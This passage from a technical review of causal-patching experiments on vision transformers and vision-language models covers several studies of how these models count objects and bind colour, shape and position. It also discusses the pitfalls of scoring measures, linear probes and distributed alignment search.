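| Restoration score | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |

The causal mediation score is about 71% of its maximum here, which agrees with the restoration score. The two scores differ for weak patches. If the patch had raised the probability only from 0.02 to 0.10, the restoration score would be 0.09, but the causal mediation score would be 27% of its maximum. This sensitivity to small effects makes logits the better choice for single attention heads, which rarely change an answer on their own, but it also makes it easy to count too many heads as important. Che and colleagues counted a head if it shifted the logit difference by more than 0.05, although a shift of 0.05 multiplies the odds between two answers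 by only 1.05. They found 43 such heads out of 784.

The restoration score becomes unstable when the gap in its denominator is small. Suppose the probability is 0.40 on the original and 0.44 on the counterfactual. A patched probability of 0.43 scores 0.75, and changing it by 0.01 changes the score by 0.25. In the first example, the same change would alter the score by only 0.011. Keeping only pairs that the model answers correctly doesn't prevent small gaps. With ten possible counts, "five" might come first with a probability of 0.30 on one image and second with 0.28 on the other.

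Salazar and colleagues set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, which stops a few extreme values from dominating the average. But this hides patches that push the answer the wrong way, and it turns random error around zero into a small positive average. A better remedy is to set a minimum gap in advance and report how many pairs fall below it. Another is to divide the sum of the numerators over all pairs by the sum of the denominators, so that a pair with a tiny gap has little weight.

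All three measures involve only one or two answers, so they can miss other counts the model gives. For example, a patch from a five-object image into a two-object image may produce "four". The logit difference between "five" and "two" would rise without showing that the model had given neither answer. Recording the model's actual answer as well would show this. Che and colleagues reported the share of pairs in which the answer flipped to that of the other image, which is cruder than a restoration score but does not depend on a denominator.

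### Six patches in a counting ViT

Huang and Chang fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, a 12-layer network that splits images into 32-pixel squares, to choose a count from 1 to 10. The network had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their dataset has 1,000 images, 100 for each count, with three quarters used for training and the rest for testing. Every object is a black square that fills one token or a black rectangle that fills three. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images after 225 passes through the data, and they patched the version from pass 250.

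In their main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. They copied three groups of tokens in both directions, one layer at a time, and measured the logit difference between "two" and "one".

| Tokens copied | From | Into | Answer | Layers at which it flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those over the rectangle | Two-object run | One-object run | 1 → 2 | Early |
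| The empty ones where the rectangle would be | One-object run | Two-object run | 2 → 1 | Early |
| The one over the square | Two-object run | One-object run | 1 → 2 | Middle |
| The one over the square | One-object run | Two-object run | 2 → 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Two-object run | One-object run | 1 → 2 | Final |
| CLS token | One-object run | Two-object run | 2 → 1 | Final |

The first two results are unavoidable at the network's input, because copying the rectangle's tokens there amounts to drawing the rectangle. The experiment also shows that this effect ends after the early layers. The square's token then becomes both sufficient and necessary. In the final layers, only the CLS token can change the answer.

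It's unclear why the rectangle's own tokens no longer have any effect in the middle layers if its presence now affects the answer through the square's token. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is passing information from the object tokens to the CLS token in these layers, but call this account preliminary. A natural next test would be to copy the square's and the rectangle's tokens together.

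The experiments also included scenes with more objects, where patching often failed to produce the full count. The layers in this table are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Image copied from | Image copied into | Tokens copied | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2, at layers 7–8 |
| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one square | 2 |
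| Rectangle and two squares (3) | Two squares (2) | Both squares | 3, at layers 6–9 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle | 2, at layers 6–8 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and one square | 3, at layers 6–7 |
| Rectangle and three squares (4) | Rectangle (1) | Rectangle and any two squares | Never 4 |

They restored a count of 3 when starting from 2 but not from 1, and they never restored a count of 4. They conclude that the object tokens in the middle layers hold only inaccurate information about the count. Another explanation is that accurate information exists but is spread over more tokens than they copied. Copying every token at one layer would certainly have given "four", so the missing information must have been in the third square, the background or the CLS token. They don't report patching the whole background, which would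 have been the obvious way to distinguish the two explanations.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Huang and Chang compared these results with *linear probes*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, here the count, from a token's activations. If it succeeds, the information is *decodable* from that token, though the model may not use it. For each image, Huang and Chang took one random object token, one random background token and the CLS token.

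| Token and depth | Accuracy of the probe | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, early layers | Low | Copying an added object's tokens flips the answer |
| Object tokens, middle layers | Rising gradually | Flips the answer |
| CLS token, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | None |

The architecture partly explains the last row, because after the last attention step nothing in an object token can reach the CLS token and affect the answer, whatever a probe finds there. In the middle layers, a probe can read the count from the CLS token almost perfectly, yet replacing that token doesn't change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the later layers are still adding information from the object tokens, which belong to the other image and could override the copied count.

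The evidence for the opposite mismatch, in which patching works but probing fails, is weaker. The probe has to distinguish ten counts, while the main patch only has to turn one into two. If a token perfectly separated "one" from "more than one" but held no other information about the count, a probe would get all the images of one object right and could only guess among the other nine counts. Its total accuracy would be 20%, which looks like failure, but copying the token might still flip "one" to "two". The probes also had 768 inputs and, with this split of the data, only 750 training images, so they may have fitted accidental patterns and missed real ones. A probe trained only on images of one and two objects would be a fairer comparison.

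Che and colleagues point out that a linear probe can count objects in simple synthetic images with over 99% accuracy before the VLM has processed the input. In such cases, the probe's accuracy reflects the images more than the model.

The patching results rest on 20 pairs and one trained network. Huang and Chang write that the patterns held generally across the pairs but don't report a score for each. Even if the patterns held in all 20 pairs and the pairs were a random sample, they could still fail in up to about 14% of such pairs, at the 95% confidence level. More pairs would reduce this uncertainty but would not show what happens in another network. A second model, fine-tuned on the same images from a different random seed, might gather the count at other layers or in other tokens. Fine-tuning on drawings may also have created the mechanism.

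Results from 20 pairs in one network are enough to refute the general claim that a model uses whatever information a probe can read from it, but not to show that ViTs in general count objects in layers 6 to 9.

### Where the count sits in vision-language models

VLMs that were not fine-tuned for the experiment are a better guide to models in use. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3.5 using drawings of one to nine coloured shapes in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (CVPR 2026). In the patching experiments, each shape was the size of one image token.

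They scored most patches with a measure of their own, the Causal Influence (CI) score:

CI = ½ [ (gain in probability of the predicted answer) + (loss in probability of the old answer) ]

The predicted answer is the one a hypothesis implies, which need not be correct for either image. The score therefore suits counting, where a patch may combine two numbers into a third. The score has no denominator, so small gaps don't make it unstable, but its maximum depends on how confident the model was. In the invented example above, the patch would score 0.63 and a perfect patch 0.90.

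Hasani and colleagues first compared the effects of the image tokens and the question tokens. When they replaced the image tokens with tokens from a picture with a different number of objects, the answer usually followed the new picture (CI 0.57). Replacing the question tokens had almost no effect (0.03). Zeroing the image tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.65 on average, compared with 0.05 for the question tokens.

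The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that zeroing the image lowered the answer's probability by 0.95 for one object but only 0.45 for nine. The smaller drop doesn't show that the image matters less for large counts, because a probability can't fall by more than its starting value, and the model probably gave "nine" a much lower probability to begin with. Dividing each drop by the starting probability, much as a restoration score does, would have shown whether a difference remained.

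The researchers built CountScope to find out which image tokens hold the count. It copies activations from a picture into a very simple prompt with a placeholder object and a counting question, then records the number the model gives. In images of 3 × 3 tokens, the probability of the correct total was 0.48 for object tokens and 0.44 for background tokens. In images of 10 × 10 tokens, it was 0.42 for object tokens and 0.61 for background tokens. The background can therefore carry more information about the count than the objects do. However, these averages cover one to five objects, so the larger images had at least 95 background tokens and at most five object tokens. If the researchers copied all the tokens of each kind together, the background had the advantage of many more tokens.

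The token over the third object, counting from left to right and top to bottom, tended to produce the answer "three", as if the model kept a running count. The pattern was noisy. In pictures of five objects, the token over the third object gave "three" with a probability of 0.71, but the token over the fourth gave "five" more often than "four" (0.49 against 0.34). With lists of words, the same test gave nearly perfect results up to seven items.

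Two further patches tested the idea of a running count. Take a source picture of six objects and a target picture of four.

- *Copy the last two objects of the source over the first two of the target.* If the model continues from the copied count, the remaining two objects should bring the answer to 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. In Qwen2.5-VL, answers predicted in this way had an average probability of 0.49, compared with 0.38 for the old answers. With only one copied object, the old answer remained more likely (0.56 against 0.24).
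- *Copy the last two objects of the source over the last two of the target.* The answer should then be 6, because the model appears to report the highest count that any object token holds. When the source had fewer objects, the answer tended to fall to the count of the last object left in place. The CI scores for this rule were 0.80 to 0.87 with two copied objects.

The second result is much stronger than the first. Both rules predict numbers that a simpler account would not, so even moderate scores are informative.

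Qwen2.5-VL's low accuracy is a weakness of these experiments. When a picture contained only one kind of shape, the model counted correctly 31 to 44% of the time, depending on the prompt. The researchers averaged over all samples, so many of their patches probably started from a wrong answer. InternVL3.5 counted correctly in more than 90% of these pictures when the question followed the image, and it showed the same two patterns. This suggests that the running count isn't just a side effect of poor counting. Making each shape only one token wide may have contributed to the errors. In sparse 280-pixel images, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% as the objects grew from 14 to 56 pixels.

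Larger counts also appeared at deeper layers. Using CountScope on a picture of nine objects, Hasani and colleagues found that the numbers from one to nine became readable one after another between about layers 5 and 16. This fits Che and colleagues' results for the same model, in which the last prompt token takes over from layer 15. *Getting to the Point* patched a fine-tuned version of the model and also found that the shift from image tokens to later tokens depended on the number of objects when the model answered directly. If each additional object needs more layers, a model of fixed depth will eventually run out of them, which would help explain why VLMs count so badly beyond small numbers.

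### Masking stones on a board

The last experiment, from *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), has no second image. It uses drawings of 19 × 19 Go boards in which each stone is 14 pixels wide and fills one token. The researchers trained a small VLM from scratch to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. The model has two layers in its vision encoder and two in its language model. It counted perfectly up to 49, the highest number in its visual training.

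They then masked the tokens of one to five black stones in the encoder's output. If every token contributes one stone to the total, masking k of them should lower the answer by exactly k. The answer fell by k in nearly every case for one to three stones and slightly less often for four. For five stones, the paper gives both 77.2% and 73.25%. Checking the answer against an exact prediction is a stricter test than checking only whether it changes.

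The paper mostly describes the operation as masking the tokens in the attention calculation, but in one place as replacing them with background noise. The difference matters for the result with five stones, because masking a token shifts its share of attention to the remaining tokens, and the researchers suspect that this shift caused the errors. A rendered counterfactual of the same board without the five stones would avoid the problem, because the tokens copied in from the empty points would take up attention much as any other empty point does. The reverse patch would also show whether a stone's token is sufficient to add one to the count, which masking can't test.

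The study also includes an example of decodable information that the model doesn't use. The model never gave the right count on boards with 50 to 99 stones, but a probe trained on the encoder's output recovered the exact number, even for 120 stones. The researchers conclude that the encoder represents quantity well and that the model fails only when it has to turn the quantity into a word.

But their probe classifies one token at a time by whether it contains a black stone, and the researchers then add up the 361 results, so the counting happens outside the network. The probe shows that each stone can still be detected in its own token, which is expected when every stone fills one. Another of their tests is better evidence for their conclusion. When the model only had to classify whether a board and a line of text contained the same number of items, it was right more than 70% of the time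 on boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%.

### One stone each, or a running count

In all three studies, changing a few image tokens was enough to change the answer. The effect depended on which tokens were changed and, where the researchers compared layers, on depth. The studies differ on what an object's token contains. In the stone-counting model, it contributes one to the total. In Huang and Chang's ViT, it also carries some sign that other objects are present, but not enough to give the full count. In Hasani and colleagues' VLMs, it carries a running count of the objects.

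These findings may all be correct for their own models. The intervention came after only two layers of vision encoder in the stone study, in the middle of a 12-layer encoder in Huang and Chang's, and in a 28-layer language model in Hasani and colleagues'. A running count suits a language model because tokens attend only to earlier ones, whereas a ViT's global attention imposes no such order.

A single rendered pair could distinguish the three accounts within one model. One image would show three objects and the other five, with the last object in reading order identical and in the same place in both. The patch would copy that object's token from the five-object run into the three-object run. The answer should stay at three if each token contributes one object, and change to five if the token holds a running count. An answer of four would resemble Huang and Chang's result.

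None of the three studies controls for total area, which rises with the number of objects unless their size changes. Hasani and colleagues kept the size of the shapes constant in their patching experiments. On the Go boards, the number of white stones varies independently enough that the model can't rely on the total number of stones, but the black area is still exactly proportional to the number of black stones. Area tracks number less closely in Huang and Chang's images, because one rectangle is as large as three squares. A model that measured only black area would confuse the two, and theirs made no errors. But in their main pair, adding the rectangle quadruples the black area, so the tokens that flipped the answer could still carry information about area as well as number.

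In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs on 10,800 drawings of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures, including a condition with constant total area. The four better models were right 78% of the time when every object had the same standard size and 79% when total area was constant. The three weaker models improved from 20% to 32%. Evidently, the models don't need total area to grow with the number. However, the constant area equals that of 100 standard-size objects, so the objects are larger than standard in every picture with fewer than 100. Hasani and colleagues found that larger objects are easier to count, and that alone could explain the improvement.

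Fu and colleagues trained probes on images of equal-sized dots to look for the count in the model's activations. Total area rises with the number of dots in those images, so a probe can succeed by using area instead of count. The missing experiment is to patch between images with different numbers of objects but the same total area, and check whether the same tokens and layers change the answer as before.

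## Separating colour, shape and position in scenes with several objects

To answer "What colour is the square?" about a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a model has to link red to the square. A list of the features in the picture (red, blue, square, circle) isn't enough, because a picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same list. Psychologists call the task of matching features to objects the *binding problem*. A model that combines the wrong features makes a *binding error*, such as reporting a blue square in the first picture.

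Binding, which means associating each attribute with the right object, makes patching harder to interpret. In a scene with one object, a researcher can change the colour and leave everything else the same, but with several objects, one edit often changes more than one fact that the model could be using.

### Why one pair is not enough

Suppose the original image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the question is what colour the square is. In the counterfactual image, the shapes swap places but the colours stay where they were, giving a red circle on the left and a blue square on the right. A researcher copies one attention head's output at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run, and the answer changes from "red" to "blue".

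The head may carry the colour blue. But it may also carry the square's location, which is "right" in the counterfactual run. If later layers use this location to look up a colour in the original image, they find the blue circle and answer "blue" as well. Repeating the experiment on a thousand pairs of this kind wouldn't help, since both explanations predict the same answer every time. A different counterfactual image does help:

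| Counterfactual image | Answer if the head carries the colour | Answer if the head carries the location |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle on the left, blue square on the right | Blue | Blue |
| Blue square on the left, red circle on the right | Blue | Red (no change) |
| Red circle on the left, green square on the right | Green | Blue |

The second image keeps the square in the same place, so a head that carries only the square's location has nothing new to transfer. The third image separates the two explanations even though it changes both location and colour at once, because each explanation predicts a different answer.

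When the output can't distinguish the explanations so clearly, the researcher needs several kinds of pair, chosen to allow for components that carry more than one variable. Suppose one kind changes colour and position, and another changes shape and position. A component that carries colour responds only to the first kind, one that carries shape only to the second, and one that carries position to both. But a component that carries both colour and shape also responds to both kinds, so these pairs can't distinguish it from one that carries position. If each kind of pair changes a single variable instead, the kinds that produce an effect show which variables the component carries.

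### Three conditions for three stages

Assouel and colleagues used a small set of pairs to separate three stages of processing in seven VLMs from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In their two-object captioning task, a picture might show a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. Given the prompt "In this image there is a red square and a", the model should continue with "blue".

Assouel and colleagues hypothesise that the model does this with *position IDs*, internal vectors that mark where an object is, independently of its colour and shape. Attention heads at the words "red square" find that object in the image and retrieve its position ID, "left". At the last token, other heads select the ID of the object missing from the caption, "right". A third group then uses this ID to retrieve the object's features from the image tokens. They call the three groups ID retrieval, ID selection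 and feature retrieval heads, and designed one patching condition for each.

The counterfactual image swaps the two objects, putting the blue circle on the left and the red square on the right, and keeps the same caption. The researchers patch head outputs from the counterfactual run into the original run at the words that describe the red square. In the counterfactual run, these heads retrieved "right", which is the blue circle's position in the original image. The selection heads should therefore treat the object on the right as already described and choose "left". The red square is on the left, so the model should describe it again and answer "red".

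**Positions swapped, last token patched.** The images and caption are the same as before, but the researchers copy head outputs at the last token. In the counterfactual run, the selection heads selected "left" because the blue circle was there. The red square is on the left in the original image, so the prediction is again "red". Feature retrieval heads should have no effect here because the unmentioned object is the same blue circle in both runs, so they return "blue" each time.

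This test changes the target object's features and patches the last token. The red square stays on the left, and a green triangle replaces the blue circle on the right. The selection heads select "right" in both runs, so copying their output should change nothing. The feature retrieval heads now return the triangle's colour, and the predicted answer is "green".

At the last token, the two kinds of pair therefore give opposite results for the two kinds of head:

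| What the copied head carries | Positions swapped | Target's features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Position ID of the unmentioned object | Red | Blue (no change) |
| Features of the unmentioned object | Blue (no change) | Green |

The researchers have to separate retrieval from selection by where they patch, because both conditions use the same images and predict the same answer. A head that acts at the words "red square" can't be the one that chooses the next object at the end of the caption.

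In Qwen2-VL, the ID retrieval heads were mostly in layers 12 to 16, the selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27, which is the order the hypothesis requires. The model's unpatched activations showed a similar pattern. At the last token, the target's position was most clearly represented in layers 18 to 21, and its features in layers 23 to 26. The 2025 preprint by Assouel and colleagues included only the two last-token conditions and reported slightly different layers for them.

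The evidence is weaker for the first stage than for the other two. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the causal mediation scores, averaged over 50 samples, reach about 0.2 for ID retrieval heads and about 2 for feature retrieval heads. Shifts of 0.2 and 2 in the logit difference multiply the odds between two answers by 1.2 and 7.4 respectively. Retrieval may be spread over many heads and several words, which would make each head's effect small. Still, with 784 heads and 50 samples, some heads will score above zero by chance, so the clustering of high scores in neighbouring layers is better evidence than any single head's score.

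The test is also weak because "red" is the only wrong colour in the original picture and is already in the caption. A patch that disrupted the model's tracking of what it had mentioned could also make it say "red". Three objects would give a more specific test. If the caption mentions the first two, the counterfactual image can put the third in the place of either one, and the hypothesis predicts which of the two mentioned objects the model will repeat.

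### Testing the position IDs themselves

Copying a head's output moves everything in it, and a position ID is only one possible ingredient. To isolate it, Assouel and colleagues averaged each head's output over many images in which the object had the same position but different features. Colour and shape should mostly cancel out in this average, leaving an estimate d(i) of the ID for position i. They then changed the head's output o to

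o′ = o + α · (d(new) − d(old))

where α sets the strength of the edit. If the model uses position IDs, it should now describe the object at the new position, whatever that object looks like. For the feature retrieval heads, they edited the *query*, the vector that determines what a head looks for.

The edit worked more than 79% of the time for all three groups of heads in all seven models, on computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. This figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best combination of α and number of heads that the researchers tried in each case.

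A position ID could mean "in the centre of the picture" or "at the bottom right of the group of objects". Swapping two objects changes both kinds of position, so it can't distinguish these meanings. Assouel and colleagues placed a 2 × 2 group of objects in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so that one object was always in the centre of the grid but its place within the group varied. They then copied the output of the selection heads from one picture to another. The second picture's caption left out two objects, one in the same place on the grid as the first picture's target and the other in the same place within the group. Which of these the model named showed which kind of position the heads carried. The Qwen models mostly used the position within the group, while the LLaVA models showed a less clear preference. This experiment also answers part of the objection about two-object scenes,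 because there are two unmentioned objects and each hypothesis predicts a different one.

The next test looked for the IDs in the image tokens. An attention head compares its query with a *key* from each token and gives more weight to the tokens whose keys match. It then collects a third vector, the *value*, from those tokens. Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape and exchanged the estimated position IDs in the keys of two objects:

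K₀′ = K₀ + α · (d₁ − d₀)

K₁′ = K₁ + α · (d₀ − d₁)

Here K₀ and K₁ are the keys over the two objects, and d₀ and d₁ are the average keys at their positions. The pixels and values stay the same, so a head that looks for the first position should now retrieve the second object's colour. The edit was highly effective in all six models for which the paper plots it. The researchers made the edit before the model added its built-in position code to the keys, so the effect doesn't come from altering that code directly.

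They set α to 2, twice the value needed for an exact exchange. A doubled edit can show that a direction controls where the heads attend, but not that the model's normal differences along that direction are large enough to do so. The preprint helps because it reports the same exchange at normal strength in Qwen2-VL, with four objects. Success rates were 93 to 99% in the layers where feature retrieval takes place.

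The IDs also worked in a different task. Five of the models had trouble with questions such as "What colour is the object directly above the red circle?" Adding the correct object's ID, estimated from the caption task, made their answers considerably more accurate. This shows that the same vector points to the same location in both tasks, but not that the models could have found the location alone, since the researcher supplied it.

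These experiments all patch the language model, so they don't establish where the position IDs come from. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the vision encoder is the main source of information about the order of objects, and that the language model adds a secondary signal of its own. If so, researchers who look only in the language model will miss the main source of position IDs.

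### Binding IDs in text and images

The idea of a content-free index came from research on text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, proposed that a language model adds the same vector, a *binding ID*, to the tokens of an entity and the tokens of its attribute. In the text "The key is in the red box. The coin is in the blue box," the words "key" and "red" would share one ID, and "coin" and "blue" another. Swapping the IDs of the key and the coin should make the model place the key in the blue box, although the text is unchanged. Such edits do produce systematic binding errors.

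Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, extended the idea to VLMs. Their model receives a synthetic image of 3D objects and a text about them, and must match each object to its description. They conclude that an object's image tokens share a binding ID with the words that refer to it, and that each object has a different ID.

A binding ID could simply mark an object as first or second, regardless of where it is, whereas a position ID, as Assouel and colleagues define it, depends on the object's location. The two are easy to confuse in a picture because objects in different places would also have different binding IDs. One way to separate them is to keep the picture the same and mention the objects in the opposite order. IDs that depend on the order of mention should swap between the objects, while those that depend on location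 should stay with their objects.

### Giving each explanation its own answer

The third row of the first table separated two explanations with a single pair. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used the same approach for five possible outcomes. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. An invented pair with four panels shows how the design works:

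| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Star, T | Heart, P | Moon, K | Cross, R | Star |
| Counterfactual run | Moon, A | Cross, B | Heart, D | Star, C | Heart |

These images are not a rendered pair in the usual sense, because nearly everything differs, including the question. Yet the answer after patching still identifies what the copied activations carried:

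- *T* means that the patch had no effect.
- *D* means that it copied the finished answer from the counterfactual run.
- *K* means that it copied a pointer to panel 3, and the model then read the letter in that panel of the original image.
- *P* means that it copied the request for a heart, which the model then located in the original image.
- *R* means that it copied the layout of the counterfactual image, in which the star is in panel 4.

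Gandikota and colleagues copied the entire residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. When they copied any layer up to 20, the model still answered T at least 99.6% of the time. Copying layers 23 to 29 made it answer K, and copying layer 30 or later made it answer D at least 95% of the time. So the last token holds a pointer to a panel before it holds the letter. This matches the order of selection and feature retrieval in Assouel and colleagues' models, but here a single experiment distinguishes the two stages.

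The researchers then looked for the heads that produce the pointer. At the word that names the shape, copying the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 changed the answer to K in 85.9% of cases. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads from those layers did so in at most 0.1%. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs, chose how many to use on another 100, and reported results for 500 further pairs. Using separate pairs for each step guards against chance findings much better than scoring every head on the same 50 samples.

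Patching queries and keys separately showed how the heads locate the panel. Copying the queries of eight heads produced P in 81.0% of cases, so the queries carry the request. Giving eight heads the other image's keys produced R in 83.1%, so the keys carry the layout. Making both changes produced K in 95.0%. An ordinary rendered pair that differed only in the star's position could have identified the same heads, but a successful patch would not have shown whether they carried the request, the layout or the resulting pointer.

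This design makes the task artificial. Each shape is paired with an arbitrary letter, and the panels form a single row. Questions about an object's colour have fewer convenient answers, because the researcher needs five different colours and has to check that the model can name them all.

### When objects share features

Binding is harder when objects resemble each other. "Red" is enough to find the only red object in a picture, but when the picture contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, neither colour nor shape alone is enough to identify any of them.

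Assouel and colleagues compared four-object scenes of this second kind with scenes in which no two objects shared a colour or shape. The model again had to name the object missing from the caption. When objects shared features, accuracy was much lower and the activations represented position less clearly. To test whether poor position IDs caused the errors, they averaged the selection heads' outputs for each position over correct trials with distinct objects, then inserted the average for the correct position into trials with shared features.

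| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after patching | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of the position IDs cause binding errors. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, supports a weaker claim, because most of the drop remained after patching in three of the four models. An average ID may be a poor substitute for a precise one, in which case ID failures explain more of the drop than the column shows. But the patch also gives the model the correct location, so it could fix mistakes unrelated to a blurred ID, such as losing track of which objects the caption had mentioned. Inserting the same average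 into failed trials with distinct objects would show how much the patch helps in general.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (*Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, 2026) looked for the source of the interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first showed the model single letters in four colours and four shapes, and compared the activations for the 16 combinations. If the model represents colour and shape separately, a green T should be fairly similar to a green L and a red T, and less similar to a red L. If it has a separate code for each combination, every pair of different objects should be equally dissimilar. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

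The second number doesn't support combination codes, even partially, because a model with perfectly separate codes for colour and shape would produce the same 0.63. Suppose that the ideal similarities for separate codes are 1 for identical objects, ½ for objects that share one feature and 0 for the rest. Across all 256 entries of the 16 × 16 table, this pattern has a correlation of √0.4, or 0.63, with the ideal pattern for combination codes, because both assign the highest similarity to identical objects.

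Separate codes let a model describe combinations it has never seen, but they also mean that a red L activates part of the code for a red T. In a search for a particular letter in a particular colour, Qwen2.5-VL attended mostly to wrong objects that shared one feature with the target. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes binding errors.

The evidence for that step comes from similarities and attention weights, not from patching. A model that searches competently might also attend to near matches, just as a person looking for a red T checks the other red letters. A rendered pair could test the claim directly. The original image would contain a green target T and a red distractor L, and the counterfactual would make the L green. If the shared colour interferes, copying the L's tokens from the counterfactual run into the original run should make the answer worse.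 The scenes in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) would suit a larger study because they surround a target with distractors that match either its colour or its shape, and they can be redrawn to change the correct label.

### Moving colour without shape

Position is relatively easy to separate from colour and shape because the researcher can choose which tokens to copy. An object's colour and shape are in the same tokens, so copying a whole token moves both. *Distributed alignment search (DAS)* tries to copy only the part of a token's activation vector that carries one variable. It learns directions in activation space for that variable by training them so that patching along them has the predicted effect.

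In the version that Lepori and colleagues used, the patched vector is

h′ = h + Rᵀ M R (h̃ − h)

where h is the original activation and h̃ the one from the other run. The matrix R rotates the vector into a new set of coordinates. M is a mask that has a 1 for each coordinate to be copied and a 0 for each one to be left alone, and Rᵀ rotates the result back. If every entry of the mask is 1, this is ordinary patching. Training adjusts R and M until the patch produces the predicted answers, with a penalty that keeps the number of copied coordinates small. The network's own weights don't change.

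The study by Lepori and colleagues predates the work on position IDs. Its token-aligned images combined 16 shapes and 16 colours into 256 objects. They fine-tuned several pretrained ViTs on a same-or-different task, in which "same" meant both colour and shape matched. The CLIP model they studied most closely classified 99.3% of the test images correctly.

The researchers chose training pairs for which copying the model's verdict from the other image couldn't produce the right answer. For example, the original image might contain an orange cross and a brown cross, which the model calls "different", while the other image contains a brown object and is also labelled "different". Replacing the orange cross's colour with brown from the other image makes the two crosses match, so the answer should become "same", although both images are "different". The researchers built similar pairs for changing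 "same" to "different", and for shape instead of colour.

A test of whether colour can move without shape should take the brown from an object with a different shape. If the brown object were another cross, copying its entire vector would also produce the right answer. If it were a star, a patch that also copied the shape would leave the pair "different", and only a patch limited to colour would succeed.

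When an object covered four tokens, the researchers trained one set of directions for all four. They shuffled the source object's tokens during training, so the patch could work only if each token carried information about the whole object. They trained a separate patch for each attribute and layer, and tested each one on pairs from the model's test images.

In the early layers of the CLIP model, separate directions for colour and shape passed these tests. From layer 5 onwards, patches on the object tokens succeeded no more often than chance. The tokens may still have held the colour, since the model starts to compare the two objects at about this depth, so later edits come too late. DINOv2, another pretrained ViT, gave similar results, but colour and shape were less separable in the other models.

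Lepori and colleagues also tried colours that none of their images contained. They took two objects of the same shape but different colours and replaced the colour part of each object's vector with the same new vector, which should make the objects match. Adding the vectors of two real colours worked well in layers 2 and 3, but random vectors didn't work at all. The model's comparison is therefore only partly abstract, since it depends on vectors that resemble real colours.

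A harder task shows why the labels of the pairs matter. The model saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs had the same relation, either "same" or "different". The researchers could not prevent every shortcut here, and a patch that copied a verdict instead of a colour would succeed about half the time. Patches in the deeper layers succeeded at about that rate, and Lepori and colleagues suggest this shortcut as a possible reason.

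### Can DAS find directions the model does not use?

A patch trained to have a certain effect may produce it in a way that the model never uses itself. *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen.

Suppose an activation has two perpendicular directions, a and b. The value along a is −1 when the object is red and +1 when it is green, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the value along b, and the model outputs "green" when that value is positive, but it is 0 for every normal image. Copying either value alone from a green run into a red run has no effect, because the value along a is unused and the value along b is 0 in both runs.

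We now copy the direction halfway between them, v = (a + b)/√2. The two runs differ by 2a, and the part of this difference along v is √2 · v = a + b. The patch therefore raises the value along a from −1 to 0 and the value along b from 0 to 1, and the model answers "green". DAS would select v, and the researcher would conclude that v carries the colour, although the model never uses v to represent colour.

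Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the earlier paper's formal definition of an illusion is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept as correct can also meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss DAS as a whole, but the example with a and b still shows that a successful patch alone doesn't prove that the model normally uses the patched direction.

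The risk depends on where one applies DAS. In a Base-size ViT, the MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 values, which the network compresses into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the output and can serve as *a*. The residual stream has no such built-in surplus, because all the later layers read from it. Lepori and colleagues cite the dispute and, as good practice, apply DAS to the residual stream for this reason.

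They also ran a control that took the colour from the wrong object in the other image. These patches did no better than chance, which rules out that the colour was spread over every object's tokens, or that any disturbance along the learned directions would change the answer. The control doesn't rule out the illusion. In the example above, copying v from one red object into another would also change nothing, because the two don't differ along a. The failure from layer 5 onwards is somewhat better evidence against the illusion, since it shows that there are places where DAS can't produce the desired answer.

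Rendered scenes allow a more direct check because, after moving green into the red square, the researcher can draw the picture that the patch is supposed to imitate, with a green square in the same place and everything else unchanged. If the patch is faithful, the patched vector should be close to the one the model computes from this picture. In the example, the final answer is "green" in both cases, but the picture gives +1 along a and 0 along b, whereas the patch gives 0 along a and 1 along b.

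## Testing whether the finding holds for photographs

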